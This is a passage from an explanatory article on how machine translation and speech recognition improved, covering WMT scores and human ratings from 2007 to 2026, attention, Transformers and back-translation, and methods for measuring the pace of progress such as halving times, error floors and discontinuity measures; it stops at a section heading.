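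Each worker saw one translation at a time. For fluency, workers rated how much they agreed that the text was fluent. For adequacy, they also saw the reference and rated how well the translation expressed its meaning. Workers never saw the source sentence, so they needed to know only the target language, but they could not check whether the reference was accurate.

Crowd workers can click at random, so the experiment included a check. Each batch of 100 translations contained 70 system outputs, 10 exact repeats, 10 references and 10 outputs that the researchers had damaged. They inserted stray words to test fluency ratings and deleted a run of words to test adequacy ratings. They discarded every worker who did not reliably score the damaged versions lower than the originals. This removed over 40% of the workers and left about 140,000 of 220,000 ratings. About 99% of the remaining workers gave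 the repeats much the same average score as the first time.

The texts of 2012 might have been harder than those of 2007. To correct for this, the researchers ran a single current system on both test sets and treated the drop in its score as the increase in difficulty. If $B$ is the score of the best entry of a year and $C$ the score of the current system on that year's texts, then

$$\text{corrected gain} = (B_{2012} - B_{2007}) + (C_{2007} - C_{2012})$$

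These are the averages over the seven language pairs. METEOR is another automatic score based on matching words.

| | Best 2007 | Best 2012 | Raw gain | Current system, 2007 texts | Current system, 2012 texts | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 53.5 | 58.0 | +4.5 | 64.1 | 58.2 | 10.4 |
| Adequacy | 54.0 | 56.0 | +2.0 | 65.0 | 56.7 | 10.3 |
| BLEU | 25.6 | 27.7 | +2.1 | 41.5 | 30.0 | 13.5 |
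| METEOR | 41.1 | 40.1 | −1.0 | 49.2 | 41.1 | 7.1 |

The paper describes the result as both a 10-point and a 10% improvement. The first is correct, because a 10-point gain from a starting level of about 54 is a rise of nearly 20%.

More than half of the fluency gain, and four-fifths of the adequacy gain, comes from the correction. The languages also differ a great deal:

| Direction | Fluency, raw | Fluency, corrected | Adequacy, raw | Adequacy, corrected |
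|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | +9.7 | 22.1 | +5.7 | 20.6 |
| German to English | +2.2 | 9.6 | +3.3 | 14.3 |
| French to English | +2.4 | 10.3 | −1.2 | 7.5 |
| Spanish to English | 0.0 | 9.2 | −3.3 | 7.8 |
| English to Spanish | +8.6 | 12.4 | +4.7 | 11.8 |
| English to French | +6.9 | 8.8 | +5.1 | 7.4 |
| English to German | +1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

Without Czech, which started from the lowest level, the corrected averages fall to about 8.5. English to German hardly improved, which is not very surprising because phrase-based systems were known to struggle with German, where parts of a verb can stand far apart and words change their endings.

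The correction assumes that the current system had equal exposure to both test sets in training, which may not be true. WMT publishes its test sets with their references, and the 2007 set had been public for several years longer than the 2012 set. If the current system's training data included the 2007 texts, its scores on them would be too high, and the correction would wrongly count the excess as progress. Graham and her colleagues do not raise this possibility, but some of their figures look suspicious. The current system beat the best 2007 entry by 15.9 BLEU points on the 2007 texts, but beat the best 2012 entry by only 2.3 on the 2012 texts. From Czech to English, it scored 52.3 on the 2007 texts, more than double the best 2007 entry's 25.1. That is also higher than the score of about 40 that one competent human translation received against another in the earlier example of the prisoner's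 transfer to Miami.

The published scores are also consistent with a real slowdown in progress. If translation had improved a lot by 2012 and very little afterwards, a current system would be far ahead of the 2007 entries and about level with those of 2012. Testing a system trained only on pre-2007 data on both test sets would help to distinguish the two explanations.

If the 2012 texts were at least as hard as the 2007 ones, the raw gains are a lower bound and the corrected gains are closer to an upper bound. On that assumption, fluency rose by between 4.5 and 10.4 points in five years, and adequacy by between 2.0 and 10.3.

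### Neural translation on the WMT 2014 test sets

Progress is easier to track from 2014 onward, because researchers kept using that year's WMT test sets for English to German and English to French. Each has about 3,000 sentences from news articles. The sets served as a common benchmark for translation, roughly as Switchboard did for speech, but for a much shorter time.

The 2014 baseline came from phrase-based systems, which scored 20.7 BLEU for translation into German and 37.0 into French. French word order is closer to English, and a German translator has more ways to build the same sentence, so German output shares fewer n-grams with the reference translation. The gap therefore doesn't mean that the French translations were almost twice as good.

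The first neural systems to compete with phrase-based translation had an encoder and a decoder, like the end-to-end speech recognisers. In the version that Sutskever, Vinyals and Le tested in 2014, the encoder compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-size vector, and the decoder generated the translation from it. Five such networks together scored 34.8 on French, below the best phrase-based entry. In 2015 the same three researchers and two colleagues reached 37.5, helped by a fix for rare words, which early neural systems could not produce. That year, Thang Luong, Hieu Pham and Christopher Manning scored 23.0 on German by combining eight networks.

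#### Attention

A single vector has room for only so much, and translations of long sentences suffered. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio proposed a remedy in 2014, attention, which Luong's group also used. The encoder now keeps one vector $h_j$ for every source word. Before the decoder writes a word, the network does three things:

1. It compares the decoder's current state with each $h_j$ and gives each source word a relevance score $s_j$.
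2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:
$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$
3. It adds up the source vectors in those proportions, $\sum_j a_j h_j$, and uses the result to choose the next word.

Suppose the source is "the red house", the decoder has produced "la", and the relevance scores are 0 for "the", 1 for "red" and 3 for "house". The weights are then about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so the next word depends mostly on "house", and "maison" comes before "rouge". The network learns to produce useful scores in training because they reduce its errors, so nobody has to program this reordering.

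#### Google's neural system

In September 2016 Google described the system that was to replace its phrase-based translator. Its encoder and decoder each had eight recurrent layers and were connected by attention. The language models in that year's Switchboard systems were also recurrent. Google split rare words into frequent fragments so that the system could build any word from them. Eight of these networks combined scored 26.3 on German and 41.2 on French.

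Google asked people to rate French translations from the same test set on a scale from 0 to 6. The phrase-based system averaged 3.87, the neural system 4.46 and human translations 4.82. The neural system thus closed about three-fifths of the gap to human translations, though it scored only 3.4 points higher on BLEU's 100-point scale. These figures are from before a final round of training that aimed directly at higher BLEU-like scores. That round added 0.8 BLEU points but didn't improve the human rating, which was 4.44 afterwards. The comparison fits the earlier guess that BLEU understated the gain from neural methods, but one comparison can't settle how much quality a BLEU point represents.

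#### The Transformer

A recurrent network must process a sentence one word at a time, which makes training slow. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google, introduced the Transformer, a network without recurrence. The Transformer uses attention to update the vector for each word with information from the other words in the sentence. In "the bank of the river", for example, the vector for "bank" can receive information directly from "river", however many words separate them.

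For each word the network calculates three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every key to get the relevance scores, and then mixes the values in the resulting proportions. With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole step is

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V$$

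Here softmax converts scores into weights, as shown above, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that nearly all the weight lands on one word. Each layer computes attention several times in parallel with different learned vectors, so that one set can capture grammar and another meaning, for example. Since attention alone ignores word order, the network adds a signal for each word's position.

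The larger Transformer scored 28.4 on German and 41.8 on French (one passage of the paper gives 41.0). It did this as a single network and took less computation to train than its rivals. Its lead on French over Google's combination of eight separately trained networks was well within the differences that tokenization can cause. Its two-point lead on German was more credible.

#### Back-translation

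All these systems learned from sentences paired with human translations, which are in limited supply. Text in a single language is far more plentiful, and back-translation, which Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch introduced to neural systems in 2016, makes use of it. To improve an English-German system, developers have a German-English system translate ordinary German sentences into English. They then train the English-German system on the resulting pairs, with the machine's English as the source and the original German as the target. The English contains mistakes, but the system learns to write German from sentences that people wrote.

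In 2018 Sergey Edunov and colleagues at Facebook and Google did this with more than 200 million German sentences and a Transformer. They reported scores of 35.0 on German and 45.6 on French, or 33.8 and 43.8 when measured with sacreBLEU. The 2014 phrase-based score on French was 35.8 under WMT's own scoring, which is comparable to sacreBLEU, so the gain from 2014 to 2018 was 8.0 points on that basis and 8.6 on the usual one. The choice of scoring program therefore changes the French scores by more than a point but the gain by only 0.6.

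The 6.6-point jump on German is the largest in the series, and it partly reflects how WMT made the test set. About half of the set's English sentences had been translated from German. Back-translation trains a system on this kind of input, and later experiments showed that its BLEU gains came mostly from that half. In 2020 Edunov and others had professional translators judge the output, and the translators also found an improvement on sentences originally written in English. Back-translation therefore did improve quality, but BLEU is a poor measure of how much.

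Scores on these two test sets hardly changed after 2018. A much deeper Transformer scored 46.4 on French in 2020, only 0.8 points above the 2018 result. By then the test texts and their reference translations had been on the web for years, so they are a poor test of any model trained on web text.

### Large language models at WMT from 2023 to 2025

WMT continued to issue new test sets and have people judge the entries. Microsoft claimed in 2018 that its Chinese-English news translations matched human ones, and the organisers responded to stronger systems by testing more kinds of text and longer passages. In 2023 they added a new type of competitor, the large language model. Such a model is trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, then trained further to follow instructions. It can translate when asked, although it was not built for translation.

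The WMT organisers subtitled their 2023 findings "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet". OpenAI's GPT-4 was already among the leaders for some languages that year. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) subtitled the next report, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, "The LLM Era is Here but ...". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, won in nine of the eleven language pairs in 2024.

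The 2025 round was larger. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems, including 36 submitted by participants and 24 that the organisers collected from language models and online translation services. The task included 30 language pairs, and professional annotators judged translations for half of them. For most of these pairs they used Error Span Annotation, which combines marked errors with an overall score. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese they used the more detailed MQM scheme.

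Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 language pairs. The human reference translations were in the winning group for only six of 15 language pairs. Most participants also built on language models, usually by further training an existing one on translations.

WMT keeps a separate "constrained" category for smaller open systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) defines a constrained system as one that uses only public data and models, has at most 20 billion weights, and is free for others to download. The best of these was Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, with seven billion weights. It placed in the winning group of its category for ten language pairs, although it did considerably worse with human judges than in the automatic ranking.

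A system that does well in one language can fail in another. Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, has little text for training. The preliminary ranking scored Bhojpuri translations with chrF++, which counts matching runs of letters and words, because the usual learned metrics were unproven for the language. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.6 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 28.8. The University of Amsterdam's entry scored only 9.7, though it was in the top ten of the automatic rankings for Egyptian Arabic and Czech.

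#### Why the 2025 texts were harder

The 2025 findings are subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". If nearly every system translates a sentence well, including it adds annotation costs but barely helps to show which system is better. Kocmi and colleagues therefore selected difficult texts, using a network that predicts from the source text alone how well machines will translate it. They averaged the network's paragraph scores over each document, removed garbled documents by hand, and kept the hardest of the rest.

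They had enough material to do this for news, social media and speech. For English news, they also used only opinion pieces, which have a more complex style than event reports. For speech, they started with about 2,700 YouTube videos per language, took a 30- to 50-second clip from each, and discarded 90% of the clips. Manual checks then removed about two-thirds of the rest. The literary text was a story by an amateur writer, published online in April 2025, so few systems could have trained on it.

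Speech was the hardest type of text to translate and literature the easiest. The organisers suspect that speech recognition errors made speech harder. Participants received the audio and an automatic transcript made with Whisper, and systems that relied on the transcript had to translate its mistakes too. The literary result is less surprising given that the organisers had too few stories to select the difficult ones.

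Selecting harder texts makes the 2025 test better for evaluating that year's systems, but it also makes the results harder to compare with those of earlier years. A system could have improved since 2024 and still have received lower ratings because the texts were harder.

### The 2026 round

The 2026 round added several smaller languages. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced translation from English into Armenian, Belarusian, Kazakh, Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, among others, with instructions for translating each text. *In the Blind* (2026), an analysis of the released human ratings, counts 48 systems in 23 directions and 561,481 marked errors, more than five per annotated item. Annotators graded 49% of the errors as major. The total includes errors from weak systems as well as strong ones, so it does not measure the error rate of the best systems.

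WMT entries are using more computation for each translation. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a language model writes a draft and then a series of revisions. Further language model calls compare every pair of versions, and the version with the most votes becomes the translation. In tests on the 2025 data, comparing pairs worked clearly better than scoring each version separately.

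*Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its own translation models, gives scores for many current models on the 2026 texts. Two automatic judges, both built on language models, compared the output with reference translations. The scores below cover 20 language pairs and leave out Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. All the general-purpose models ran in "thinking" mode, writing out intermediate reasoning before answering.

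| System | Tencent's judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 91.3 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 89.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.1 | 79.2 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion weights | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 66.5 | 67.0 |

Tencent's judge averages scores from a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, and models from those two families rank highest. The second judge uses an OpenAI model and also ranks them first, so bias towards related models probably doesn't explain the whole result, but the order among the leaders is uncertain. The gap between the leaders and an ordinary online translation service is much larger than the gaps among them, and it appears with both judges. Without thinking mode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 83.7 instead of 92.6 with the first judge.

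A second automatic ranking, in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), also puts strong general-purpose models near the top and small open models near the bottom.

Older test sets are quickly becoming too easy for the top systems. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report from Cohere, describes WMT24++, an expanded version of the 2024 test set, as significantly easier than the 2026 set and mostly "solved" by the top systems. This is one developer's assessment, but if it is right, a test from 2024, when machine translation was still described as "not solved yet", approached saturation in two years.

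Rescoring surviving outputs from every year with one metric would give a single trend line, but it is hard to find a suitable metric. COMET looked suitable in 2020, but *Hy-MT3* reports that in the WMT26 comparison of metrics with human judgement, a 2022 version of COMET reached an average agreement of 0.736, hardly better than a variant of BLEU at 0.725. The best language-model judges reached about 0.83. They could in principle rate old and new translations together, but their scores have no fixed unit either. On translation between Mandarin and minority languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92 with one of Tencent's two judges and 72 with the other.

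### The record by series

Scores in the table are comparable only within a series. The WMT 2014 figures use the tokenized BLEU that most papers reported, but even within this series, a gap of a point or two between papers may come from differences in scoring.

| Series and measure | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST progress test, Arabic to English** (BLEU) | 2008 | BBN, combined systems | 41.9 |
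| | 2009 | BBN | 43.8 |
| **NIST progress test, Chinese to English** (BLEU) | 2008 | ISI / Language Weaver, combined systems | 29.9 |
| | 2009 | ISI / Language Weaver | 32.3 |
| **WMT 2007 and 2012, seven pairs** (fluency / adequacy out of 100, no correction for difficulty) | 2007 | Best entries | 53.5 / 54.0 |
| | 2012 | Best entries | 58.0 / 56.0 |
| **WMT 2014, English to German** (BLEU) | 2014 | Phrase-based | 20.7 |
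| | 2015 | Recurrent networks with attention | 23.0 |
| | 2016 | Google's neural system | 26.3 |
| | 2017 | Transformer | 28.4 |
| | 2018 | Transformer with back-translation | 35.0 |
| **WMT 2014, English to French** (BLEU) | 2014 | Phrase-based | 37.0 |
| | 2015 | Recurrent networks | 37.5 |
| | 2016 | Google's neural system | 41.2 |
| | 2017 | Transformer | 41.8 |
| | 2018 | Transformer with back-translation | 45.6 |
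| | 2020 | Deeper Transformer with back-translation | 46.4 |
| **WMT 2024** (human ranking) | 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Won 9 of 11 pairs |
| **WMT 2025, harder texts** (human ranking) | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Won 14 pairs |
| **WMT 2026, 20 pairs** (Tencent's automatic judge, out of 100) | 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, thinking mode | 92.6 |

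## Measuring the pace and testing whether it changed

Both technologies clearly improved, but it is harder to tell whether they improved faster in some years than in others, because the answer depends on choices that the scores don't settle. A sensible procedure goes like this:

1. Keep to one test and one way of scoring.
2. Choose a scale on which equal steps represent roughly equal progress.
3. Choose the periods to compare, preferably for a reason that does not come from the scores themselves, such as a change of method.
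4. Fit several rival curves to the earlier results, including one in which the pace never changes.
5. See which curve best predicts later results.

### Keeping the test fixed

The Cambridge speech group's recogniser had an error rate of 19.3% on Switchboard in 2000. Woodland, Evermann and colleagues (2002) described a successor with a better training method, better adaptation to speakers and a new search program. Its error rate in NIST's 2002 evaluation was 23.9%. The test calls had changed, so a line through these two figures would show errors rising by almost a quarter in two years, although the recogniser had almost certainly improved.

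The remedy is to run old and new systems on the same recordings. Hain, Woodland and colleagues (2000) found that Cambridge's 2000 system made 11% fewer errors on the 1998 test than the group's 1998 system. NIST's results for 2000 also include a run of the 1998 evaluation system from Dragon, a maker of dictation software. Such reruns can link one test to the next, but they are rare.

The top BLEU scores in NIST's 2008 and 2012 translation evaluations can't show whether translation improved, because the test texts changed in between. A 2017 review of progress across several areas of AI compared those scores and concluded that translation had not improved at all. The Arabic-to-English score had fallen from 0.48 to about 0.40, and the Chinese-to-English score had risen from 0.30 to 0.32. On the texts that NIST held fixed from 2008 to 2009, nine of ten scores rose.

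### Choosing a scale

The simplest measure of pace is how many percentage points the error rate falls each year. This measure works poorly near zero, because a system with a 4% error rate cannot make the five-point improvement that is possible at 40%.

A better default is the proportion of errors removed. If the error rate falls from $E_1$ to $E_2$ between the dates $t_1$ and $t_2$, the halving time is

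$$T = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{\log_2(E_1/E_2)}$$

An error rate with a constant halving time forms a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic error axis. On this scale, a fall from 40% to 20% counts as the same amount of progress as a fall from 4% to 2%.

The 2017 review also made this mistake at first, describing progress in image recognition as slowing down because accuracy levelled off after 2012. Readers objected that accuracy has to level off as it approaches 100%. If the error rate halves twice, from 16% to 8% and then to 4%, accuracy rises by eight points and then by only four. The reviewer corrected the mistake by plotting the logarithm of the error rate instead, and found a roughly straight line from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012.

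A slowdown can still show up on the logarithmic scale. On MNIST, a test of handwritten digits, the best error rate roughly halved within five years, from between 0.7% and 0.8% in 1998 to 0.4%, but took about fifteen more years to nearly halve again, to 0.21%.

### The Switchboard calculation

The table applies both scales to the best published results on Switchboard. The last column assumes an error floor of 4%, explained below.

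| Period | WER | Points per year | Halving time | Halving time with a 4% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 4.7 | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 2000 to May 2015 | 19.3% to 8.0% | 0.75 | 11.8 years | 7.8 years |
| May 2015 to August 2017 | 8.0% to 5.1% | 1.3 | 3.5 years | 1.2 years |

Progress in the late 1990s was almost four times as fast as in 2015 to 2017 when measured in percentage points, but slightly slower when measured by halving time. Progress was slowest from 2000 to 2015 on both measures.

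The first row is much weaker evidence than the other two, because its 43% comes from an earlier test with different calls. The starting level is also uncertain. Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* quotes an early Switchboard paper that reported an error rate of around 50% and called it a significant improvement. Starting from 50% in 1995 would shorten the first halving time to 3.6 years.

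Cambridge's rerun on the 1998 test points the other way. The error rate fell 11% between the 1998 evaluation and March 2000, which implies a halving time of 7 to 13 years, depending on the month of the first evaluation. The result comes from a single laboratory, and half of the 1998 test was CallHome, but both systems transcribed the same calls. *New Features in the CU-HTK System* shows that the other half of the 1998 test came from Switchboard-II, whereas the 2000 test used the original Switchboard collection. If the 2000 calls were easier, the speed-up between the late 1990s and 2015–2017 was larger than the table suggests.

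### How the error floor changes the answer

No recogniser can reach 0% on a test whose reference transcripts contain mistakes or whose recordings are ambiguous. If an ideal system would still have an error rate of $F$, only the excess over $F$ can shrink, and the halving time becomes

$$T_F = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{\log_2\dfrac{E_1 - F}{E_2 - F}}$$

With a floor of 4%, the excess fell from 39 points to 15.3 in the first period and from 4.0 to 1.1 in the last. Subtracting 4 points removes little of a 43% error rate but most of a 5.1% one. The assumed floor therefore has the greatest effect on the most recent period, which is the one people usually want to know about.

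| Assumed floor | Halving time, 1995 to 2000 | Halving time, 2015 to 2017 | 2015–2017 compared with 1995–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3 years | 3.5 years | 1.2 times as fast |
| 2% | 4.0 years | 2.4 years | 1.7 times as fast |
| 3% | 3.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.1 times as fast |
| 4% | 3.7 years | 1.2 years | 3.1 times as fast |

The same scores are consistent with a slight acceleration or a threefold one, and nobody has measured the floor. The 4% figure is a 1997 estimate of human error that Saon and colleagues cited in their 2015 paper. Human error is a poor substitute for the floor, because people also get tired and mishear words that are clear on the recording. In 2017, Saon and colleagues tested three professional transcribers, whose error rates ranged from 5.1% to 6.1%. With a floor of 5.1%, the excess in August 2017 would be zero and the formula would break down.

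*On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reported IBM's later result of 4.3%, the last figure in the Switchboard record, so the floor should be no higher than that. However, IBM chose some of the system's settings by trying them on the same test, which probably lowered the figure a little.

### Moving the start and end of a period

The only reason to divide the record at May 2015 is that IBM published a result then. The year 2011, when deep networks arrived, is a more natural dividing point. Microsoft's error rate fell from 16.1% in 2011 to 5.1% in August 2017, a halving time of 3.6 years, almost the same as the 3.5 years for the shorter period. Starting from the 11.5% of 2013 or the 10.4% of 2014, both listed in *wer are we*, gives a halving time between 3 and 3.6 years.

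If the earlier period ends in 2011 instead of 2015, its halving time rises from 11.8 years to 42, because the error rate fell only from 19.3% to 16.1% in eleven years. Moving the boundary therefore turns a threefold acceleration into a nearly twelvefold one, although the pace of the later period hardly changes. With the 4% floor, the acceleration is even larger, with halving times of about 32 years before the boundary and 1.7 years after it.

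The twelvefold figure is misleading, though. IBM's 2004 system would probably have had an error rate of 11% to 13% on Switchboard, as estimated earlier from its results on other tests. If so, the halving time from 2000 to 2004 was about 5.5 to 8 years, and there was little or no progress from then until 2013. The 16.1% of 2011 would also have been worse than the 2004 result, so part of the improvement measured from 2011 would be only catching up. Starting from the estimated record of 11% to 13%, which still stood in 2011, gives a halving time of 4.4 to 5.4 years up to 2017.

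The measured pace depends more on when the period ends than on when it starts. The halving time was about 15 years from August 2017 to May 2021, and 6.7 years from May 2015 to May 2021. A measurement in late 2017 would have put the pace at three to four times the average for 2000 to 2015, but by 2021 the same calculation gave less than twice that average.

### Predicting the 2021 result

Fitting rival curves to the results up to August 2017 and using them to predict the error rate of May 2021 is a better test than only checking how well they fit old results, because a sufficiently flexible curve can fit any set of results. Each curve below starts at an error rate of 5.1%.

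| Curve | Predicted WER, May 2021 |
|---|---|
| Straight line at the 2015–2017 pace, 1.3 points per year | 0.3% |
| Constant halving time of 3.5 years, no floor | 2.4% |
| Constant halving time of 1.2 years towards a 4% floor | 4.1% |
| Constant halving time of 9.1 years, the average from 2000 to 2017, no floor | 3.8% |
| No further change | 5.1% |
| **Actual result** | **4.3%** |

The straight line and the fast curve without a floor did badly. The fast curve with a 4% floor did best, and it was a fair prediction in that the 4% figure had been in print since 1997. But the curve with a single slow rate since 2000 was only half a point off. The curve with the floor implies that recognition sped up a great deal and then reached the limit of the test, while the slow curve implies that it never sped up. One later result can't show which is right, especially when its developers partly tuned their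 system on the test.

The results in between don't help much. *wer are we* lists 5.0% for December 2017 and 4.9% for April 2020, though the list may omit a slightly lower figure. Both the floor curve and the slow curve would have reached 4.2% by April 2020, so predicting no change would have been more accurate than either.

CallHome is more informative because its error rates were further from any plausible floor. Their halving time was about 13 years from 2000 to 2015 and about 4 years from May 2015 to March 2017. Tüske and colleagues reached 6.8% in 2021, down from 10.3% in March 2017, a halving time of 7 years. The 2021 rate would have been 7.9% at the average pace from 2000 to 2017 and 5.0% at the pace of 2015 to 2017. The actual result lies between them, so the speed-up seems to have been real, but it later partly faded. Tüske and colleagues also reached 5.2% on NIST's 2004 set, down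 from IBM's 7.7% in 2017, which is a similar pace. Nobody had repeatedly tested on that set, so tuning is less likely to explain the improvement there.

### One-off jumps and steeper slopes

A new method can improve a score once, or it can make all later improvement faster. Suppose the error rate has been halving every ten years. If a new method removes a third of the errors at once and the old pace then resumes, systems stay about six years ahead of the old trend. If the method instead shortens the halving time to five years, the error rate doesn't drop suddenly, but the lead over the old trend grows by a year every year. After six years the error rates in the two cases are about the same, and after twenty the rate is much lower in the second case.

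AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, developed a measure for jumps, which it describes in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It counts how many years of earlier progress arrived in one step. If a score moves from $x_1$ to $x_2$ between $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the earlier trend was $r$ units per year, the size of the jump is

$$D = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{r} - (t_2 - t_1)$$

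In an example from AI Impacts, a technology that had been gaining two units a year went from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. The group calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

Dividing by $r$ makes the result depend heavily on the earlier trend, which a researcher has to judge. The group assumes a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly have another shape. On those assumptions, the records of British warship weight contain several jumps of more than ten years, but they contain none if the researchers expect growth to follow a hyperbola, a curve that keeps getting steeper.

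Image recognition is the closest case to speech and translation. AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4%, when every entry in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25% of the images. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress at the earlier rate when measured by raw error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. All three are under ten years, which is surprising for such a famous result. The earlier trend covers just two years, so nobody can know its shape, and slightly slower progress in those years would have made the jump look much bigger.

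The same calculation works for speech. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reports that a deep network cut the error rate on part of NIST's 2003 test from 27.4% to 18.5%. Both systems ran on the same calls, so no years separate the two results. The cut equals 2.5 years of progress at the pace of the late 1990s and 6.7 years at the average pace of 2000 to 2015. It equals more than ten years only if errors were halving more slowly than about every 18 years, which they may well have been in the late 2000s. The curve of best published results, however, shows no jump. Its fall from 19.3% to 16.1% took eleven years, but would have taken about one year at the pace of the late 1990s.

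AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) also reports cases in which a jump came with a lasting change of slope. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a new material appeared in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. The air speed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year before a flight in 1956 and by 129 a year afterwards. The rating of the best chess program, by contrast, had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 20 had at least one such jump, but the group had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so that share is an upper bound for technology in general.

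After one surprising improvement, the group still uses the old slope, and it adopts a faster one only after two in a row. The Switchboard results meet this criterion. After 2011 the best error rate kept falling for six years, in at least seven steps, and the measured pace hardly depends on where in that period the measurement begins. Deep networks therefore brought more than a single improvement in speech recognition.

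### A model of record improvements

Another approach is to ignore dates and estimate how large the next record is likely to be. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, started with speedrunning, the practice of trying to finish a video game as quickly as possible, because it has long, reliable series of records. Their 25 series contain 1,731 world records, whereas the most frequently improved AI benchmark in their data has 14.

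For AI benchmarks they converted each record error rate $R$ into log odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, which behaves like the logarithm of the error rate when errors are rare. If $\Delta_t$ is the improvement in log odds from the $t$-th record to the next, the model is

$$\ln \Delta_t = \alpha + \beta \ln t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the first improvement, $\beta$ sets how quickly improvements shrink, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. Each benchmark has its own $\alpha$, but the model assumes that these values cluster around a common average. The estimate for a benchmark with only three or four records can therefore also use data from hundreds of others.

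The average estimates were $\alpha = -1.545$ and $\beta = -0.573$, so the typical first improvement is about 0.21 in log odds and the typical tenth about 0.06. If $\beta$ is above $-1$, improvements shrink slowly enough that the error rate eventually approaches zero, whereas if $\beta$ is below $-1$, the error rate levels off above zero.

Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by hiding the last improvement in each of 254 benchmarks and predicting it from the others. Always predicting no improvement gave an average error of 24.0%, and their model reduced this to 16.9%. The comparison somewhat favors the model because every hidden item was a new record, so a forecast of no improvement had to be wrong every time. The model also doesn't predict when the next record will come, and on Switchboard after 2017 the timing was the hard part. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially had an error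 of 17.3%, too close to 16.9% to distinguish the two versions with these data.

The random variation is large. A 95% range for the next improvement runs from about an eighth of the typical size to about eight times it, and roughly one improvement in fifty should be ten times as large as recent ones. In 2015, IBM cut the error rate on Switchboard from 10.4% to 8.0%, one of the largest steps on that benchmark and a change of about 0.29 in log odds. It was roughly the fifth improvement since 2000, and the model's typical size for the fifth is 0.085. IBM's step was more than three times that size but well inside the range, so it isn't unusual under the model.

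Erdil and Sevilla also inferred from $\beta$ that AI benchmarks were generally far from their floors, though they suspected that most have a floor and expected progress to slow near it. Their inference is an average over hundreds of benchmarks up to November 2021 and can't be applied to Switchboard, where Tüske and colleagues wrote that same year that they were practically at the limit.

Even speedrunning offered Erdil and Sevilla too little data on sudden changes of pace, which they call trend breaks. Only a few of the 25 series had one, and none had two. Each of those series has at least fifty records, so the dozen or so on Switchboard are unlikely to give a firm answer about trend breaks.

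### What short series and records hide

Two results are enough to calculate a halving time but not to check it. If the 2015 and 2017 error rates could each be off by 0.2 points, the halving time calculated without a floor, 3.5 years, could be anywhere from 3.0 to 4.0 years, and the one calculated with a floor, 1.2 years, could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5. These ranges don't include uncertainty about the floor itself or about whether the halving time is constant.

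Choosing the boundary after looking at the scores makes it even easier to mistake noise for a change of pace. In a series of twelve noisy results, some pair of neighbouring periods will almost always have different slopes. Someone who tries every boundary and reports the largest difference therefore needs stronger evidence than someone who fixed the date beforehand. The arrival of deep networks in 2011 is a good boundary because it can be chosen without looking at the scores, even though it did not immediately affect the best error rate.

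Records also depend on how many groups are trying. Suppose ten groups have equally good recognisers with a true error rate of 5.3%, and chance differences scatter their scores by about 0.1 points. The best of the ten will typically score about 5.15%. With a hundred such groups, the best will typically score about 5.05%, so the record would fall by 0.1 points without anyone building a better recogniser. That drop is a quarter of the difference between IBM's 5.5% and Microsoft's 5.1% in 2017. Full lists of results, including failed and middling systems, would help separate this effect from real progress, but few tests have them.

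### Whether speech recognition sped up

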